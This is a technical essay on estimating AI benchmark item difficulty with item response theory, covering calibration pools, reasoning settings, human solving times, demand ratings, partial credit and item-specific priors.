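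A cheaper way to add respondents is to run the same frontier model with different amounts of reasoning, as Patel and colleagues did. They found that two reasoning levels of one model can differ in ability as much as two different frontier models do. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 logits between low and high reasoning, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62. The gains almost disappear at the top levels, where GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from high to extra-high.

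Lower settings fill gaps below the frontier but can't extend the pool beyond the model's best setting. Suppose the model at θ = 3 also answers the example item at a low setting, with an ability of 2.1. If the two answers were independent, the standard error of b would fall from 1.25 to 1.13. Adding another independent model at θ = 3 instead would lower it to 0.91. The low setting could still be better value if it costs a tenth as much, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5, but two settings of one model are unlikely to be independent.

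Extra reasoning also helps more with some items than with others. Averaged over models, raising the reasoning setting from low to medium increased ability by 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive problems and by 0.17 on problems about following constraints. Going from medium to high helped more on constraint problems, by 0.21 logits compared with about 0.12 on the others. An item's slope estimated from several settings of one model therefore depends partly on how much longer reasoning helps with that item, and it may not match the slope estimated across different models.

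Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, instead keep only one setting per model. They study how well some benchmark scores predict others, and a near-copy of the target model in the data would make the prediction too easy. Extra settings can still be useful for calibration, but anyone testing the result should keep all of a model's settings together when splitting the data.

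### What leave-one-out tests can miss

Two calibrations suggest that individual strong models have little effect. Patel and colleagues removed each of 47 configurations in turn, recalibrated the items on the rest, and scored the removed configuration with the new parameters. No ability estimate changed by more than 0.063 logits, and the median change was 0.024. These changes are similar in size to the leaderboard's margins of error, typically about ±0.05.

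*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026) applies a similar test to item difficulties. For its non-agentic benchmarks, the researchers divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers and chose one model at random from each, then added one more from the top and one from the bottom. The 12 models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice items, then refitted it 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On 21 benchmarks, the correlation between the new and original difficulties averaged 0.993 and never fell below 0.914.

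These results are good evidence that neither calibration depends on one unusual respondent. They are much weaker evidence about a pool without frontier models, because removing one strong model leaves others of similar strength. When Patel's team removed GPT-5.4 Pro at extra-high reasoning, the pool still included the same model at high reasoning, which was only 0.012 logits lower.

In the invented example, the standard error of b is 0.64 with the five strong models in the pool. Removing any one of them raises it to at most 0.76, while removing all five returns it to 3.5.

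The measures of stability are also insensitive to errors in hard items. In GIM's scoring formula, an item's weight in a model's ability grows with the square of its slope, so an item with a slope of 0.2 counts a twenty-fifth as much as one with a slope of 1. Many of GIM's hardest items have low slopes, so their difficulties could change a lot without changing the abilities much.

A correlation over a whole benchmark can also stay high despite such errors. Suppose 950 items have difficulties with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a recalibration leaves them unchanged. Another 50 items have a difficulty of 3, but the recalibration puts them all at 2. The two sets of difficulties still correlate at 0.986.

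The 12-model study's estimates are also steadier because it uses a standard normal prior for every difficulty and fixes all slopes at the same value. When the researchers let the slopes vary, the fixed-slope version still did better on a standard model-comparison criterion for 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the varying-slope fits had sampling problems. The leave-one-out results therefore don't show that 12 models are enough to estimate discrimination. For four agentic benchmarks, whose tasks usually need strong closed models, the researchers used existing results from 15 to 66 such models and did not run the leave-one-out test.

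A more relevant test would remove the whole top tier, including every reasoning setting of those models. The evaluator would recalibrate on the rest, link the two scales through items of moderate difficulty, and compare the hard items' slopes and difficulties in logits. Removing the same number of models at random would provide a control, since shrinking the pool would itself cause some of the change. An evaluator could run this test on the existing answers from Patel's team or the 12-model study, although with 12 models the top tier would contain only two or three.

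The prediction tests by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt and by Bowyer's team left out the strongest models, and several methods failed badly. But those tests measured errors in predicted scores, which can be small even when the item difficulties are wrong. The comparison of early and recent models on MMLU examined item difficulties directly, but it included no closed frontier models.

### Removing close peers and recent models

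Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide related evidence from whole benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to logits and predicts the missing scores from an overall level for each model and each benchmark, plus two shared factors. It is related to IRT but uses benchmarks in place of items.

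To test the importance of similar models, they removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's. Predictions for the target got worse by a statistically significant amount on both error measures. Removing all the other models from the target's developer had a weaker effect that did not meet their threshold of p < 0.01. Models with highly correlated scores therefore seem to matter more than models from the same developer, which is why a test that leaves the highly correlated models in the pool is easy to pass.

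Their results also give some evidence that a pool doesn't need the very newest model. For 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they trained BenchPress only on models that were already out. With five of a new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points, and with ten, it was 2.57. The second figure looks better than it is because it counts the revealed scores as predictions with no error. Some of these models had little more than 20 scores in total, so the ten revealed scores could be almost half of those counted.

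Another experiment tested the effect of an outdated pool. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the 84 models into thirds by release date. They trained BenchPress on either the oldest or the middle third, gave it three scores for each model in the newest third, and had it predict the rest. Predictions were better with the middle third (p = 0.002 on both error measures). Both training groups had the same number of models, so pool size cannot explain the difference.

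Recent models were probably stronger, which fits the case for adding frontier models. They were also closer to the targets in other ways, such as how developers trained them, and they may have had more scores on the newest benchmarks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Training once on the strongest models in the middle third and once on the weakest, with equal numbers of scores, would show how much of the benefit comes from ability and how much from age.

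## Estimating difficulty without strong respondents

An evaluator who can't add frontier models to the pool can still estimate a hard item's difficulty from people, from the item's content, or from how weak models fail it. The evaluator has to convert each kind of evidence to the pool's difficulty scale, usually with a conversion estimated from easier items.

### Human solving time

METR's task collection includes 170 tasks, from single computer operations to AI research problems. Each has an estimate of how long it takes a person who knows the field but not the particular task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared these times with difficulty for AI models. They fitted the two-parameter model to AI results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then fitted a straight line to the METR tasks:

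log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

In the linear fit, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variance in log human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time.

They wanted to predict human times for tasks that nobody had timed. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human times, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time, although R² was only 0.45. We should expect a lower R² when tasks vary less in difficulty. If the difficulties of METR's tasks were half as spread out, with the same scatter around the fitted line, R² would fall from 0.81 to about 0.52.

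Calibrating a hard item requires the opposite prediction, from human time to difficulty. A new regression of difficulty on log time is better for this than rearranging the equation. The rearranged equation would add 0.85 units of difficulty for every doubling of human time, while the regression would add only 0.69 because it accounts for the scatter. For a task that takes 16 times as long as a typical one, the two predictions differ by about 0.6 units.

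Liu and colleagues did not test whether the relation holds for tasks too hard for their pool. On Cybench they dropped every task that no model solved, because its difficulty estimate would have been unreliable. The METR tasks used to fit the line have a similar weakness. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had no results on them, and the newest Claude model with results was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difficulty estimates for the longest tasks probably depend on a few successes by older models. A direct test would fit the line with weak models only, use human time to predict the difficulty of the tasks they all failed, and compare the predictions with stronger models' results.

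The line may not be straight either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line fitted to all the tasks would average the flat part with the steep parts and tend to underestimate the difficulty of very long tasks.

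Outside software engineering, human time can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs, and two annotators timed each task. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people. Human time was a better guide to how many steps the agents took. Agents took 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that were easy for people, and on none of the hard ones.

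Human completion time also leaves an item's slope, or discrimination, unknown. In the *BRIDGE* fit, the slope was 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional work assignments. A model half a unit below an item's difficulty would solve it 12% of the time with the METR slope and 37% with the GDPval slope.

### People as respondents

Human answers can also go directly into the response matrix. If experts solve half of a set of items that every model fails, their answers could show how difficult those items are, provided that people and models find the same things hard.

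A Bayesian extension of the Epoch index, published in 2026, did this with whole benchmarks, treating nine human tiers, from average people to committees of domain experts, as extra test-takers. A single scale did not fit both people and models, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The single-scale version therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. The full version gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability, and it predicted held-out scores much better.

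Adding people to the calibration pool extends its range only where they still outperform models. On GPQA Diamond, domain experts score 81% and the best model scores 95%, so experts would add little information about science questions that no model answers correctly. They would be more useful for abstract puzzles, where human experts still score higher than models in the extension.

The data were also too sparse to place people reliably. Only 6% of the matrix had scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different versions of the four abilities. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human tiers an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic tasks than the other six did, though both groups fit the scores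 equally well. The estimated difficulty of an agentic benchmark that only people could do would shift with the human tiers.

Some items, such as programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, already have difficulty ratings based on human results. Gjølbye and colleagues compared Codeforces ratings with difficulties estimated from 32 models' results and found a rank correlation of 0.55. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, the Codeforces ratings would put about 69% of problem pairs in the same order as the models' results. The ratings could break the tie among the 43 problems that no model solved, but the resulting order would be a rough guess.

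Testing more people does not correct for a systematic difference between people and models. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 4 for models but 3 for people of equivalent ability. As more experts answer it, the estimate will converge on 3. To measure such differences, an evaluator needs items that both groups can sometimes solve, and then has to assume that the differences are similar for harder items.

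### Ratings of what an item demands

Raters can judge what an item requires without anyone solving it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the amount of work involved. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) could meet a demand at a given level, so level 5 corresponds to one in ten thousand. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

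GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with a consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Before the human raters discussed their differences, their agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

A model's ability on one of these scales is the demand level at which it solves half the items, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. This estimate uses only that model's results, so, unlike an ordinary IRT estimate, it does not change when other models are added to or removed from the pool.

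To test the ratings, Zhou and Pacchiardi's team trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used an item's 19 numbers to predict whether the model would solve it. The team compared these predictors with two that used the item's text. The table gives the average chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved item above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

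| What the predictor uses | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Item text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Item text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings held up best on unfamiliar material, but less well for the strongest model. On new benchmarks, their figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for the reasoning model o1, which had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models. The researchers attributed part of the drop to a shortage of very hard items.

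None of these results covers a model that hasn't been tested yet. Each predictor learns from one model's answers, so a new model has to run a set of rated items first. The supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version describes a "universal" predictor for all 15 models, which performed about as well as the separate predictors. However, it takes the model's name as an input, so it can't be used for a sixteenth model.

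To estimate the difficulty, b, of an unsolved item, an evaluator also has to combine the ratings into one number. Evaluators usually fit a weighted sum of the ratings to items with well-estimated difficulties, then apply the same weights to the unsolved items. A weighted sum may not be adequate for strong models. When the researchers replaced their predictor, an average of many decision trees, with a logistic regression that adds up the ratings, the figure for o1 on new benchmarks dropped from 0.71 to 0.61, while the figure for GPT-4o stayed above 0.81.

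The scale also gives every demand above level 5 the same rating, so the ratings can fail to separate the hardest items, just as response data does when nobody in the calibration pool solves them. The best models solved many level-5 items. The researchers propose a second rubric, from 5 to "10 or above", for items that reach the top of the first.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts such ratings into an estimated success rate for the whole world population. It stresses that this measure of difficulty is fundamentally different from one estimated from responses. A question about an obscure fact could be almost impossible for most people but easy for a language model trained on the source.

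### Predicting difficulty from the text

A program can also learn to predict difficulty from an item's wording. Educational testers developed this approach to avoid testing every new question on thousands of examinees. Asking experts is cheaper, but *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites evidence that their judgements agree only weakly with IRT difficulties.

Language models can act as the judges instead. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found that ten models produced useful difficulty rankings of questions from Brazil's national school exam, but misestimated both the average difficulty and the spread. If the order is right, an evaluator can correct the average and spread by fitting a straight line to items of known difficulty. But when the known items are all easier than the new ones, the correction is another extrapolation.

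The scale used to judge difficulty can impose its own ceiling. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) asked language models to place each exam item on a percentile scale, where 100 marks the reference item that the fewest examinees answered correctly. An item harder than every reference item can therefore still only get 100.

*BRIDGE* tested text-based prediction on hard tasks. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the task descriptions and examples across the expected range, then asked how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted the tasks into four time ranges, the two models' estimates bunched together and separated the longer tasks poorly. On Cybench, the two models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times. The *BRIDGE* predictions were more accurate on both benchmarks, but they had the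 advantage of using AI models' results on the same tasks.

The *General Scales* comparison shows that text predictors can depend heavily on familiar material. The fine-tuned Llama model was as good as the demand ratings on known tasks but fell behind them on new benchmarks. The word vectors did worse than guessing on the new benchmarks, perhaps because they had learned which subjects or formats a model tended to fail in the training data. Neither test involved training a predictor on easy items and testing it only on harder ones, as calibrating unsolved items would require.

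Another approach uses a language model to imitate students of different abilities, then fits an IRT model to the simulated answers. This can produce as many simulated respondents as the evaluator wants. But a language model that can't solve an item can't convincingly imitate a student who can, unless it is given the solution. The evaluator then relies on the language model's estimate of how often such a student would succeed.

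### Partial credit

A right-or-wrong score treats a nearly complete solution the same as a blank page. Partial credit can separate them, and its main benefit for a hard item is a better estimate of the slope. Suppose the example item has two pass marks, one for partial success with a difficulty of 0 and one for a full solution with a difficulty of 3. In the graded response model, a standard extension of the two-parameter model, both marks share one slope:

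P(reaching mark k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

About 39% of the invented pool's 40 models would reach the lower mark, which is enough to estimate the slope a. By the Fisher-information formula, the standard error of a falls from 2.2 to 0.46, and that of the full solution's difficulty falls from 3.5 to 1.1. There is still a 53% chance that no model reaches full marks, in which case the data would give only a lower limit for that difficulty, though a firmer one because the slope can be estimated.

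The method depends on the shared slope. If full solutions had a slope of 1, it would report a difficulty of about 3 when the true value was 4.2. The lower mark may also test a different skill. Liu and colleagues divided each machine-learning competition in MLE-bench into three items, for a valid submission, an above-median result and a medal. Producing a valid file may depend mostly on following the competition's rules, while a medal usually takes repeated experiments. They fitted a separate slope for each item, which avoids the assumption but loses the gain in precision for the medal item.

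The easier criteria in GIM's rubrics carry a similar risk. Useful checks are whether partial scores rise with ability and whether, among items that some models solve, the weak models' partial scores predict which ones the strong models solve.

### Answer probabilities and repeated attempts

The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can distinguish one failure from another. If the two-parameter model holds, exact success rates at two ability levels are enough to determine an item's difficulty, even when both rates are only a few per cent. Weak open-weight models usually provide these probabilities, so the method does not require closed models.

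The right probability is hard to get. Takayama and Shimizu assume that a probability and a right-or-wrong answer have the same expected value. They warn that a token's probability under one prompt may not equal a reasoning system's chance of reaching the right answer under another. For a multiple-choice question, the probability also includes the chance of guessing correctly. For a written answer, it depends on the exact wording of the reference solution, so a model may give a correct proof a low probability because it would have written a different one.

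Repeated attempts measure a model's chance of success directly. To have a 95% chance of at least one success on the example item, a model at θ = 1 would need 62 independent attempts, one at θ = 0 would need 272, and one at θ = −2 would need about 5,400. On a four-option question, 11 random guesses give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, so repeated attempts at such questions mostly measure guessing.

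The evaluator also has to keep each model's success count on each task. METR's data contain repeated attempts, but Liu and colleagues scored a model as successful on a task only if at least half of its attempts succeeded. A model with two successes in eight attempts got the same score as one with none. This simplifies the fit, but it discards the rare successes that could be used to tell hard tasks apart.

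Repeated attempts by one model add no independent respondents, so an evaluator would learn more about the item's curve from ten attempts by each of ten unrelated models than from a hundred attempts by one model.

### Turning predictions into item-specific priors

Human times, ratings and text predictions can all enter the calibration as item-specific priors, as item features do in the Duolingo English Test. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* does this for METR's tasks with a two-parameter model in which each task's difficulty has a mean that depends on human time, plus a random term:

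bᵢ = β₀ + β₁ log(human timeᵢ) + eᵢ

The random term, eᵢ, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Its standard deviation, τ, determines how far an item's answers can move its estimate from the prediction. If τ is close to zero, the difficulty estimates largely follow the human times. If τ is large, the difficulty of unsolved items remains highly uncertain.

An evaluator can add demand ratings or text predictions to the same equation. These sources overlap, so treating each as a separate prior would count some evidence twice. For example, one of the *General Scales* ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the item.

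A τ estimated from items that the pool can solve may be too small for harder items, since the relation could change above the pool's range. An evaluator can partly test this without new models by holding out the hardest items that the pool calibrates well, fitting the equation to the rest, and predicting the held-out difficulties. If the errors grow with difficulty, the prior should be wider for harder items.

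Answers from frontier models can then correct the predictions. The next table shows the most probable difficulty of the two unsolved items from earlier, first after the pool's 40 failures and then after additional answers from independent frontier models at θ = 4. The items have predicted difficulties of 1 and 4, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a slope fixed at 1.

| Answers used | Item predicted at 1 | Item predicted at 4 |
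|---|---|---|
| 40 failures by the weak pool | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus one frontier success | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| The same, plus one frontier failure | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus five frontier successes | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The same, plus five frontier failures | 4.1 | 5.3 |

One frontier answer changes each estimate only slightly. After five failures on both items, the estimates still differ by 1.2 units. The answers are identical, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the predictions.

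A few frontier-model answers per item are more useful for checking the predicted difficulties as a group than individually, because a single answer gives little information about its item. Suppose 50 unsolved items have a predicted difficulty of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1, after allowing for the pool's failures. A model at θ = 4 should solve about 20 of them, or about 11 if they were all one unit harder than predicted. The difference is about 2.6 times the standard deviation expected from chance, so a single run could reveal a shared error of this size. The evaluator could then shift the predictions for the whole group.

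The check works only if the evaluator knows the frontier model's ability. A model at θ = 3 would also solve about 11 of the 50 if the predictions were correct, so a low score could mean that the items are harder than predicted or that the model is weaker than assumed. To tell which, the evaluator needs items of known difficulty that are hard enough for the model, as with the Epoch index. If no such items exist, the evaluator can use two or three frontier models of different strengths to rank the hard items, but not to measure how far their difficulty lies above the pool's ability.
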